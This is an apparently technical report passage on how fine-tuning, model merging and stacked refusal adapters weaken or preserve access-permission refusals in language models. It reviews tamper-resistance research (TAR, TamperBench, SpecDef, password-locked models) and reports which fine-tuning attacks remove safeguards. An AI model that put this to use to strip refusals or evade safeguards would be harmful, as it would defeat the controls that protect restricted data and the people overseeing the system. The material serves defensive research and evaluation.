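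A permission is also a fine distinction, and suppliers often train it on only a few hundred examples, so its update may well be small compared with a customer's. A merge that favours large changes should therefore produce false permits if the customer's model is broadly helpful, or start refusing human resources if that model is broadly cautious.

A merged model can stay safe even when one of its parents is unsafe. *MergePrint* (2024) merged the chat version of Llama 2 7B with WizardMath, a mathematics model, and found no drop in the safety score even when the chat model contributed a small share. The Gemma 3 12B result was very different. Llama 2's chat model refused almost every harmful request before merging, so its refusal margins may have been wide enough to survive, but MergePrint did not test this.

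By contrast, Hammoud and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, as Choudhary and colleagues recount. In their paper, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, they used safety data to choose how much each model should contribute to the merge. Later methods tried to separate the conflicting updates or to add safety training back as its own update.

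MergeAlign takes the second route. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that MergeAlign made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their specialist knowledge. The update it adds comes from general alignment training and includes no access policy. If the update raised both margins, a licensed clinician might lose access along with the public.

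### Locket: one refusal adapter per feature

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) stacks adapters on purpose. It is for a provider that sells features such as mathematics or database queries separately. Each lockable feature has an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for it. When a customer logs in, software outside the model checks which features the customer has paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest. The model never receives a role or key, so the prompt contains no secret to steal or share.

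The loss used to train an adapter has two parts. One keeps the model's replies to general conversations close to the original model's. The other teaches the model to refuse questions about the locked feature even when the researchers add the most harmful small disturbance they can find to its internal state. This makes the refusal harder to bypass through prompting.

The adapters interfere when the software simply adds them together. Each one pushes the model towards refusing, the pushes accumulate, and the combined model answered every prompt with a string of apologies. Locket corrects this with a cap on the size of the combined update in each layer $\ell$:

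$$c_\ell = \tau\,\max_i \lVert\Delta W^i_\ell\rVert_2, \qquad \Delta W_\ell \leftarrow \min\!\left(1, \frac{c_\ell}{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert_2}\right)\Delta W_\ell .$$

Here $\Delta W^i_\ell$ is the update from adapter $i$, $\Delta W_\ell$ is the sum of these updates, and the double bars denote the most a matrix can stretch any input. The setting $\tau$ is at most 1, so the sum is never stronger than the strongest single adapter.

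Suppose three adapters have strengths of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in some layer and all push in the same direction, towards refusal. Their sum has a strength of 2.7. With $\tau = 0.8$ the cap is 0.8, so the software multiplies the whole update by about 0.30. This brings the shared push down to a reasonable size, but it also shrinks anything that only one adapter does to about 30% of its trained strength.

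He and colleagues compared this with eight existing ways of combining adapters. They locked three of four features on DeepSeek-7B-Math and left the fourth open. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a locked feature should score 0.

| Open feature | Original score | Locket: open, locked | DARE-TIES: open, locked | Seven other methods: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.45, 0 | 0.40, 0.37 | 0 |
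| Database queries | 0.93 | 0.94, 0 | 0.93, 0.29 | 0 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.24, 0 | 0.22, 0.48 | 0 to 0.06 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.53, 0 | 0.54, 0.45 | 0 |

The way the software combined the adapters determined whether paying customers lost nearly everything, non-paying customers got much of what they hadn't bought, or both groups got what they should. Locking with Locket never lowered an open feature's score by more than 7 points in the main tests on three models.

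Locking worked less well as more features were locked. With six locked on the same model, accuracy on locked questions was 12% in history, 9% in law and 8% in psychology. Those figures understate the false permits, because a wrong answer scores zero, just as a refusal does. If the model's answers to locked questions were right as often as the original model's, it was answering about 22%, 26% and 13% of them. With seven features locked, accuracy in philosophy, which was not locked, fell from 49% to 34%.

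The researchers blame overlap between the added subjects, which all came from one exam collection. Workplace permissions often overlap too, since salaries, expenses and bonuses share much of their vocabulary.

Each new feature needs only one new adapter, but the researchers chose $\tau$ separately for each combination, with values from 0.5 to 0.9 on DeepSeek-7B-Math. A company with ten lockable features has 1,023 combinations. Choosing $\tau$ takes far less work than training a model, but someone still has to check the combinations that customers will use. The researchers also chose $\tau$ using 100 examples from each test set, which may inflate the scores slightly.

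For comparison, they trained password locks directly into the weights. With only mathematics locked, DeepSeek-7B-Math scored zero in mathematics without the password. With both mathematics and database queries locked, its mathematics score without the password rose to 0.35, close to the original 0.40. The researchers suspect that training one lock damaged the other. This is direct evidence about permissions and a reason to retest every existing rule whenever a supplier trains in a new one.

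Locket assumes that users have no access to the weights. Under that condition, prompt attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against the password locks. With open weights it offers no protection, because anyone can run the model without the refusal adapters.

### Merging as a repair

If fine-tuning has damaged a permission, the customer can average the tuned model with the released one. With released weights $\theta_{\text{rel}}$, a fine-tuning update $\delta$, and weight $\alpha$ on the tuned model, the result is $\theta_{\text{rel}} + \alpha\delta$. For a customer who trained a single adapter, this means scaling down the adapter, from $W_0 + BA$ to $W_0 + \alpha BA$.

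Suppose training on the tickets lowered the clerk's margin from 4 to −1. Under the linear approximation, keeping half the update gives a margin of 1.5, and keeping any share below 80% restores the refusal. Keeping only part of the update would also help a model that had started refusing human resources, because it moves both margins back towards their values in the released model.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) tested this kind of average on several models and tasks, without using any extra safety data. Averaging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new tasks. An average can therefore do better than it would if half an update brought half the benefit. The Gemma 3 12B merges also beat both parents on the general exam, scoring 44.3% at a 40% share of the chat model, compared with 42.4% and 39.8% for the parents.

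To repair the permission, a customer has to average with the supplier's permission-trained release. Averaging with the public base model underneath it dilutes the permission further. Averaging also can't fix rules that were already wrong at release. The experiments measured general safety, not permissions, so the customer should try several values of $\alpha$ and count errors for both roles at each one.

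### What a customer should expect

False permits are the more likely result when a customer averages the assistant's weights with those of a helpful model that never learned the rule. Averaging weakens the permission, and the other model's weights may also make the merged model more likely to answer. This risk is easy to miss because ordinary task scores can stay the same or rise.

False denials are more likely when the other parent model refuses broadly, or when several refusal adapters add up. They can also occur when a merge weakens a key. Merging two versions of the same released assistant is probably the mildest case, though each version may have drifted.

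Several common combinations remain untested in all of this work:

- a role-trained or key-trained assistant averaged with an ordinary task model, with both error rates reported
- two assistants with different role policies merged into one
- a customer's own task adapter stacked on Locket's refusal adapters
- a before-and-after average used to repair a permission

The result of a merge could be hardest to predict when the parent models have conflicting permissions. If one parent lets managers see salaries and the other does not, averaging their weights provides no rule for choosing between the two policies, and the answer a manager gets may depend on which company's fine-tuning changed the weights more.

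## Deliberate removal and attempts to make weights resist it

A customer may damage permission behaviour by accident when merging models or training on support tickets. Someone deliberately trying to get restricted salary data can choose whichever change to the weights works best, repeat it, and check the result each time. Most research on deliberate removal concerns general refusals or dangerous knowledge, so it applies to permissions only by analogy. Research on password locks is the closest to direct evidence.

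### Password locks under further training

Password-locked models show some of their abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that further training often restored these abilities without the password.

SudoLM's restricted answers also stay in the weights, so someone who can train the weights may not need its key. Replacing a leaked key would therefore not help against such a person.

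The comparison is imperfect because, without the password, the locked models imitated a much weaker model instead of refusing. The researchers were studying whether safety testers can uncover hidden abilities. The work is also from May 2024, and its main experiments locked models with about 7 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to measure how well general refusals survive changes to a model. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. The nine kinds of change were two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of harmful fine-tuning and one method that alters the model's internal state while it runs. For each model and kind of change, an automated search tried 40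 configurations and kept the most harmful result.

A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied with the harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. The average score is therefore not the rate of compliance with harmful requests, because a model that answers every request vaguely can score lower than one that answers fewer in detail.

The search rejected any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam. A model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterwards. This limit was needed because an attacker gains little from a model that has stopped refusing but can no longer answer competently. Without it, the search favoured broken models. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on the exam.

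Even with the limit, the worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The worst case is the right figure for deliberate removal because an attacker can discard failed attempts and use the one that worked.

Averaged over the 21 models, scores for the six forms of harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. LoRA scored 0.81 and full fine-tuning 0.82, so a licence that allowed only LoRA would protect even less against deliberate removal than against accidental damage. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

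In a smaller follow-up, the larger models were no safer than the 8B versions. Under the same kind of LoRA training, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3 8B reached 0.81, while Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93 and Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.83.

TamperBench has no roles or keys. Somebody attacking a permission has an easier goal in one respect, because they want false permits and probably don't mind if the altered model also refuses human resources staff.

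### The unsettled effect of post-training

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and developers usually add refusals at this stage. If more post-training also made weights harder to tamper with, it could give a supplier some protection. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it had opposite effects on tamper resistance in two model families.

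Post-trained Qwen3 models usually ended up less harmful than their base versions. The post-trained 4B model averaged 0.76 under malicious changes, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and its worst case was 0.85 instead of 0.89. Post-trained Llama 3 models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion weights and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

Part of this difference comes from the quality of the models' answers, not from how well refusals last. The two kinds of Llama model refused about equally often after tampering, but the post-trained ones scored higher because they wrote better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often and also wrote worse answers. These results don't justify choosing one model family over another for a permission, and they don't show that adding a permission makes the rest of the model's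 safety training more durable.

### What the defences achieved in TamperBench

Of the five ready-made defended models, the one with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's ability but lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

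Hossain and colleagues then built a separate set of 21 defended models by applying seven defences to each of three 8B models. The table gives the average harmfulness score under malicious changes.

| Defence | Harmfulness after malicious changes | Cost to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | Varied |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models |
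| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama 3 8B Instruct; no effect on the other two models | Varied |

The researchers used each defence's published settings for these tests, which may have been unfair to methods designed for milder attacks. They therefore tuned two defences against a much weaker form of LoRA tampering. Booster then cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. The defences can work against mild tampering, but a supplier can't stop an attacker from using a stronger attack.

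### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training judges a model as it stands. TAR judges it as it would be after somebody else had trained it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusals, and then repeat this cycle:

1. The training program makes a temporary copy of the weights and runs a short simulated attack on it.
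2. It measures how much of the safeguard the attacked copy has lost.
3. It works out a change to the original weights that should reduce this loss the next time.
4. It adds a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, updates the original weights and discards the copy.

The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}).$$

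Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from the training set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy has lost its safeguard on the examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model has become worse at ordinary text or its internal state has moved too far. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between the losses.

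In an invented example, a developer must choose between two sets of weights, and both constants are 1. Model A has a retain loss of 1.0 and a tamper-resistance loss of 3.0 after the simulated attacks. Model B is slightly worse at ordinary work, with a retain loss of 1.4, but its tamper-resistance loss is 0.5. The totals are 4.0 for A and 1.9 for B, so B is the better choice under TAR, although someone who tested only the released models might well prefer A.

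Doing step 3 exactly would require tracking how every step of the simulated attack depends on the original weights, which takes a lot of computation. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It works out the best change for the attacked copy and applies that change to the original.

The choice of loss also matters. An earlier approach to protecting against dangerous knowledge trained the model to make the attacker's loss high. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the attacker's loss rose for the first few steps, then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the model so that the attacked copy is as uncertain as possible about the restricted text, and this eventually worked throughout the simulated attacks.

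For refusals, TAR uses the direct preference optimisation loss, which SudoLM also uses to train its key, so a permission version of TAR would be easy to write down. After each simulated attack, it would check that the attacked copy still refuses without the key and still answers with it. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try this, so it is not known whether it would work.

### TAR's claims and the retests

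Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR resisted attacks lasting hundreds of training steps. Most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of restricted knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, on which guessing scores 25%. They applied up to 26 attacks to Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Subject | No defence | TAR at release | TAR, average after attacks | Best earlier method, average after attacks |
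|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This protection cost the models an average of 10.6 percentage points on other exam subjects.

The refusal version, which is closer to a permission, gave much less protection. Across five attacks, the model with TAR complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

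Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) independently tested the knowledge version in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that an earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, and the best run of each attack raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%. In the original tests, two of these attacks were reported as complete failures and the third as a partial success, with accuracy of about 45%.

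Those original figures were within the range of the repeated runs, so nobody had misreported anything. But a single run is weak evidence about the risk from an attacker who can try again. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts have about an 83% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$.

Later training on material that contained none of the restricted knowledge still brought much of it back, so TAR had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. This result is more worrying for a supplier whose customers mean no harm, because if a defence hid trained-in salaries in the same way, an ordinary customer might expose them by accident.

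The retests also found problems that appeared without further training. One released TAR model scored near chance on questions in the standard format, but above 45% when the same questions were in the model's normal chat format. A later release fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology questions. For a trained permission, the equivalent would be more false denials.

Other outside tests are similarly discouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites 2025 work that found that the best methods for durably removing knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial training when other researchers tested them. Hossain and colleagues point out that papers proposing such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

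### Why longer training wears defences down

A developer who trains against a simulated attack has to decide how long that attack lasts, but a real attacker can train for longer once the weights are released. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that this asymmetry weakens nearly all current defences, however different their methods look.

They sorted fifteen defences by aim. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The difference can be small in practice. Like TAR, CTRAP simulates an attack during training, but it teaches the attacked copy to produce an error message in ordinary conversation.

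The fifteen defences rely on four kinds of preparation:

| What the developer prepares for | Examples | How the protection can run out |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the weights or internal state | Vaccine, VAA | Training moves the model further than the developer allowed for |
| Attempts to reuse harmful information in the model's internal state | RepNoise | Training builds usable information again |
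| A short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack lasts longer |
| Harmful training that also damages general ability | SEAM, SDD | Training breaks the link between the two |

The researchers applied six of these defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran a harmful fine-tuning attack on each defended model at three strengths, continuing well past the point where many earlier evaluations stopped. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest strength, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

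One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr 7B. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout, although the defended model began with much less general ability than the undefended one (0.425 compared with 0.664). On Qwen3 8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker might reject a model that had lost so much ability, so a higher harmfulness score does not always mean that the attack succeeded.

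Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and did not test TAR itself, so they can't say how much the exact figures would vary or how TAR would compare. Still, a rise in all 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Defences that depend on recognising harmful training data are also harder to apply to permissions. A salary figure alone doesn't show whether someone is attacking the permission or training the assistant for payroll work, which is also a problem for a provider's general harm filter. A defence would have to respond to the combination of role and answer, and none of the defences in these tests does that.

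### A theoretical limit on slowing the attacker

Repeated failures in experiments don't rule out a better defence. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to establish the limits of one broad class of defences, those that increase the number of training steps an attacker needs.

Their attacker can change the downloaded weights freely but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or copy the model's behaviour into a new one. The defender acts only once, before release. The mathematics also assumes that the training data are bounded and that the parts of the network between its weight matrices don't greatly magnify what passes through them.

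The number of steps depends heavily on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. When curvature is high, a large step can overshoot and make the model worse, so training has to proceed in small steps. Under favourable conditions, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

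$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1,$$

where $L$ is a limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ is the released weights and $\theta_*$ is the weights that the attacker wants to reach. If a defender makes $L$ 10,000 times as large, this number of steps grows about a hundredfold.

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow training. The first is to trap the attacker's model in a region where the loss is high but every small step makes it higher. Such traps seem to be rare in large networks, and finding them takes too much computation. The second is to move the released weights further from the attacker's goal, but this has worked poorly because a pretrained model already lies close to the weights it needs for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss.

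Their own defence, SpecDef, does this by amplifying part of what certain weight matrices do and compensating elsewhere, so the model's answers hardly change. When the defence was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B broke down instead of restoring the harmful behaviour. But SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, harmless or not, so the customer with the printer tickets could no longer adapt the assistant. This version is therefore unsuitable for a product that customers are supposed to customise.

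The paper then proves that, under its assumptions, a defender using this kind of defence can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. It also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo such a change with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model. If $M$ is the most that any weight matrix can stretch an input, an attacker who trains a model roughly $k$ times as large can reduce $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. A value of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 when $k$ is 2 and to 100 when $k$ is 3. The defender therefore has to multiply the strength of the defence for each equal increase in model size it forces on the attacker.

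In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the defence required a model about 4, 6 or 10 times as large, depending on the defence's strength. Even at the highest strength, the average training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

The proof covers only defences that raise curvature while leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so it doesn't show that every tamper-resistant safeguard must fail. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that works by slowing harmful training, but this relies on their case against the other two routes, which rests on earlier findings rather than a proof. They also leave open whether a defender could obstruct only certain kinds of training, or combine defences to make the attacker's countermeasure much harder to carry out. For guarantees against skilled attackers, they suggest looking at encryption and hardware that verifies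 what it is running.

Developers can also leave restricted material out of pretraining, since an attacker can't uncover what a model never learned. But they may still struggle to prove that the result is safe. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point in its title.

### Raising the cost of removal

Developers of these defences can reply that critics ask too much. Tamirisa and colleagues never claimed to stop an attacker with unlimited computing power, because anyone who can pay for most of a pretraining run could train a model without safeguards. On this view, a defence is useful if removing it costs more than the attacker would gain. Even Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and similar methods may raise attackers' costs in some cases, and that protection against harmless fine-tuning would be real progress.

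There is evidence that TAR makes safeguards take more training to remove. Rosati and colleagues measured how many training steps it took to restore restricted biology knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. In four of the five conditions, the version with TAR needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as the undefended one. In the fifth, the knowledge had not returned when the run ended.

That increase may not be enough, because removing an unprotected safeguard takes little computing time to begin with. If it takes ten minutes on rented hardware, seven times as long is only seventy minutes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, accepts that open-weight safeguards are improving but calls the remaining barriers "frighteningly low". It adds that an attacker may have an AI model to help with the engineering. A defence that depends on the attacker's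 lack of skill therefore offers less protection as these models improve.

The argument that extra effort will deter tampering is strongest when few people hold the weights and the restricted answers are worth little to any of them. In the salary example, the warehouse clerk can probably type questions into the assistant but can't open the weights file on the company's server. An administrator or someone else with access to that file could tamper with it, but may have easier ways to find out what the finance director earns. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because one person can remove the permission behaviour and share the altered weights, giving everybody else the restricted answers without any of the work.

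Suppliers could at least state their claims precisely. Qi and colleagues compare model defences with household safes, for which one common rating means the safe withstood an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A similar statement for a permission would give the kinds of change tested, the amount of training and the number of repeated attempts, with the false permit rate after each. Model developers rarely publish anything like this, even for general safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests conducted before release.

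## Keeping a permission when the provider runs the fine-tuning

Hossain and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes open weights can protect them only before release. A hosted provider controls the training, so it can screen the customer's data, add its own examples, limit how the weights change, repair the tuned model, test it and decline to serve it. Except for one test of a lock for whole models, the experiments below measured general refusals or similar safety behaviour, so they apply to permissions only by analogy.

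### Screening the tickets

A provider can remove tickets in which an agent reveals someone's pay, but it can't recognise every ticket that will weaken the salary rule, because a ticket that is harmless on its own can still teach the model the wrong habit.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was good advice, such as retaining research data so that others can reproduce a study. An automatic judge had already removed the few examples it classified as misaligned. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as handling a mobile app's user data. The share of bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

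A general safety test would have missed this. The same tuned models gave bad answers at most 0.8% of the time on a standard set of questions for detecting broad misalignment. Bakman and colleagues found that the training questions and the privacy questions produced similar internal states, so training shifted both similarly. Training on a ticket in which an agent looks up a laptop's serial number for a warehouse clerk could plausibly have the same effect on how the model handles a request to look up a salary.

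### Mixing permission examples into the tickets

The provider can add examples of the behaviour it wants to keep. If these make up a share $r$ of the training data, the average loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tickets}} + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{permission}}.$$

The second term, which training on tickets alone lacks, rises whenever the refusal becomes less likely, so training pushes back.

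The choice of safety examples matters a great deal. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added one safety example for every 100 task examples, while *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) made safety examples 10% of the mix. Both tested Llama 3 8B. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over seven tasks for *DataRx* and five for *GR-SAP*. The papers used different test questions, so their columns are not comparable with each other.

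| Added safety data | Zhang and colleagues, about 1% | Fang and colleagues, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 6.3% |
| BeaverTails, a public safety dataset | 59.2% | 31.6% |
| Aegis, another public safety dataset | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | – |
| Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | – |
| GR-SAP's model-written examples | – | 0.6% |

Adding BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding nothing. Both groups blame noisy examples. For a permission, an added example in which the clerk gets a salary figure would train the model to make the leak the provider wants to prevent.

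DataRx looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. It scores a reply by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on typical refusals, minus how closely it resembles its state on harmful answers. It then ranks each request by the score of a reference refusal minus the score of the model's own reply. For example, if the reference refusal scores 0.5 and the model's reply scores 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and training on that request would help little. If the model's reply scores −0.3, the gap is 0.8 and the request ranks near the top.

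DataRx also selects only from examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. A simpler method that had the same restriction and balanced the types of harm lowered the BeaverTails figure to 27.9%. About two thirds of DataRx's advantage over random examples may therefore come from this restriction, and the rest from the ranking. These methods generally changed task accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points.

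GR-SAP uses the model itself to generate its examples, which are safety-related requests with answers. Filters discard poor or repeated requests, and a separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, which the pipeline then revises. Llama 3's harmful compliance was 0.6% when the flagged examples were kept with revised answers, compared with 5.0% when they were removed. Its task accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points, but Mistral 7B's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun resolution.

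A supplier could build permission examples the same way, by asking the released assistant salary questions under both roles and correcting any answers that don't follow the employer's access rule.

### How many examples to add to a thousand tickets

A reasonable starting point is to add 50 salary questions for every 1,000 tickets. Each question is written twice, once from the warehouse role with a refusal and once from human resources with the answer. The resulting 100 examples make up 9.1% of the mix.

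The figure of 50 comes from Bakman and colleagues, who tried adding between 10 and 250 examples of good privacy advice to their 1,000 training examples. Fifty were enough to return the rate of bad privacy answers to its level before fine-tuning. General safety examples did not reliably help, even when the researchers added 4,000. The salary rule therefore needs examples about salaries, not just general refusals. Doubling the number covers the second role, which Bakman and colleagues did not test.

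The total is also close to Fang and colleagues' preferred share of 10%, which means 111 added examples per 1,000 tickets (111 of 1,111). Adding more examples is not always safer. When they raised the share towards 30%, or 429 per 1,000, Llama 3's harmful compliance on one adversarial test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on school mathematics. They suggest that the extra data blurred the model's safety boundaries.

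When they had enough cases that the model had got wrong, Fang and colleagues drew half of their added examples from those cases. In the invented test described earlier, the released assistant answered the clerk on 4 of 100 salary questions and refused human resources on 6. If those errors fell on different questions, a supplier would need about 250 new questions to find 25 that the assistant gets wrong. The supplier should keep these new questions separate from its test questions.

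Fifty pairs may be too few, because Bakman and colleagues took their added examples and test questions from the same generated collection, and real employees phrase requests less predictably. But 1,000 added examples may be more than a customer with 10,000 tickets needs, since Zhang and colleagues' 1% came to only 69 to 102 examples per task. Nobody has established whether the share or the absolute number of added examples matters more.

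The answers for human resources are included to limit false denials. Zhang and colleagues found that mixes that made models safer generally also made them refuse more harmless requests, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same problem when researchers add too many safety examples. The pairs should include the role line exactly as the login software writes it, since that line is the only difference between them.

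### Penalising drift from the released model

Instead of only showing the model what to say, the provider can penalise it for departing from the released version. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. Suppose the released assistant opens its reply to the clerk with a refusal 90% of the time and a helpful phrase 10% of the time, while the model in training has reached 50% for each. The divergence is

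$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

With a penalty strength of 3, this adds about 1.1 to the loss.

Penalising every token can interfere with learning the customer's task, so *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the penalty to 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", to which a safety-trained model gives much higher probability than its base model does. The paper's method, PACT, compares the two models' probabilities for these tokens at each position in a reply and leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely unconstrained.

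One experiment with PACT fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Harmful compliance on one test rose from 7% before training to 94.5% with ordinary training and 29.5% with PACT. Accuracy in mathematics was 80.9% with PACT and 81.7% without it. The older method of protecting the first few tokens of a reply left accuracy at only 56.0%, slightly below the untuned model's.

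That experiment is a harsher test than fine-tuning on a batch of support tickets. PACT's only test on wholly harmless data used news classification, where ordinary training raised harmful compliance only from 7% to 8%. PACT brought it to 6% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so a customer with clean data might lose accuracy for protection it hardly needs.

PACT also uses a second reference, which hides the user's prompt from the released model so that a harmful prompt can't distort the reference. This gave PACT its largest single improvement, reducing harmful compliance from 51.5% to 10.5% in one comparison. But the same method isn't safe for preserving a permission, because the user's role is in the prompt. A reference that can't distinguish human resources from the clerk would pull the model towards giving both the same reply.

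If the provider computes the penalty only on tickets, the penalty constrains replies to tickets but may do little for replies to salary questions. The provider should therefore compute it on the paired salary examples, with the full prompt, so that the model keeps refusing one role and answering the other.

### Limiting which directions may change

A penalty makes some changes expensive, while a projection removes them. *SafeAnchor* (2026) first estimates the directions in weight space that matter most to safety and collects them in a matrix $V$. At each training step it removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along them:

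$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g .$$

If the gradient is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is protected, the training step uses (0, 4). The task may need that first coordinate, so SafeAnchor can restore part of it in layers that matter less to safety. Restoring a quarter of it gives (0.75, 4).

For the salary rule, the protected directions would have to include those that affect the clerk's refusal margin and those that affect human resources' margin. A small training step would then leave both margins roughly unchanged. The protection could wear off over a long run, because Springer and colleagues' argument about curved training paths applies to directions measured only at the start.

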